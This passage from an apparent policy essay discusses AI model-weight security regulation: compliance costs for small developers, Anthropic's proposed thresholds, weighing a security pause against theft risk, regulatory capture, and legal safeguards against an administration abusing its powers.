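A $50 million network costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that brings in $500 million. In defence contracting, security rules have deterred some small businesses from seeking work, according to Mitch and colleagues. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds protect start-ups, but the Institute for Security and Technology compares OpenAI's audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to compete with the leaders.

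Duties should depend on how dangerous a model is, with no blanket exemption for small firms, since a dangerous model is just as useful to a thief if a small company made it. Small developers should get help paying to meet those duties. The NSA and CISA already test some defence contractors' networks for free and could do the same for small developers with dangerous models.

The objection about foreign rivals depends on how much of its lead a developer would lose to a pause and how much to a theft. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival and loses 23 percent of that lead by pausing for six weeks to improve its security. In the earlier example, good defences cut the yearly chance of theft from 30 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the better defences would save an expected 25 percent of it in the first year alone, slightly more than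 the pause took away. If a theft would wipe out only half the lead, they would need about two years to make up for the pause.

The argument about speed is weaker for security than for many other rules, because poor security can also give away the lead. It is stronger at SL4 and SL5, where the measures slow researchers down every day and nobody has shown how much they reduce the chance of theft.

### Capture and abuse

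A regulator that approves companies' own plans has to rely on people who understand those plans, and most of them work for the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the most technically capable party can always influence an agency that keeps revising its standards. A default rule written in advance limits that influence, since even an official sympathetic to a company could not approve a plan that fell below it. The regulator could also choose the testers. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random and paying them from a common fund. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully.

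Developers worry more about an administration that uses security rules to punish a company it dislikes. LawAI, a legal research institute, said the executive's use of powers not designed for AI, without due process for the company, was a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. A statute would tell officials what evidence they need, but it would also give them stronger powers to abuse. As safeguards, Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, require it to treat similar models alike, and possibly require it to go to court for a remedy.

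These limits can go too far. Hashim reports the complaint that the October draft would have a court weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. An agency that could never act on its own judgement would also be slow to respond to an ongoing break-in. A staged break-in gives a court more objective evidence than an official's opinion of a model, because the court can check whether the testers copied the dummy file. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a developer for 14 days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. Federal judges already review classified evidence in private, so the government could prove a fault without publishing it.
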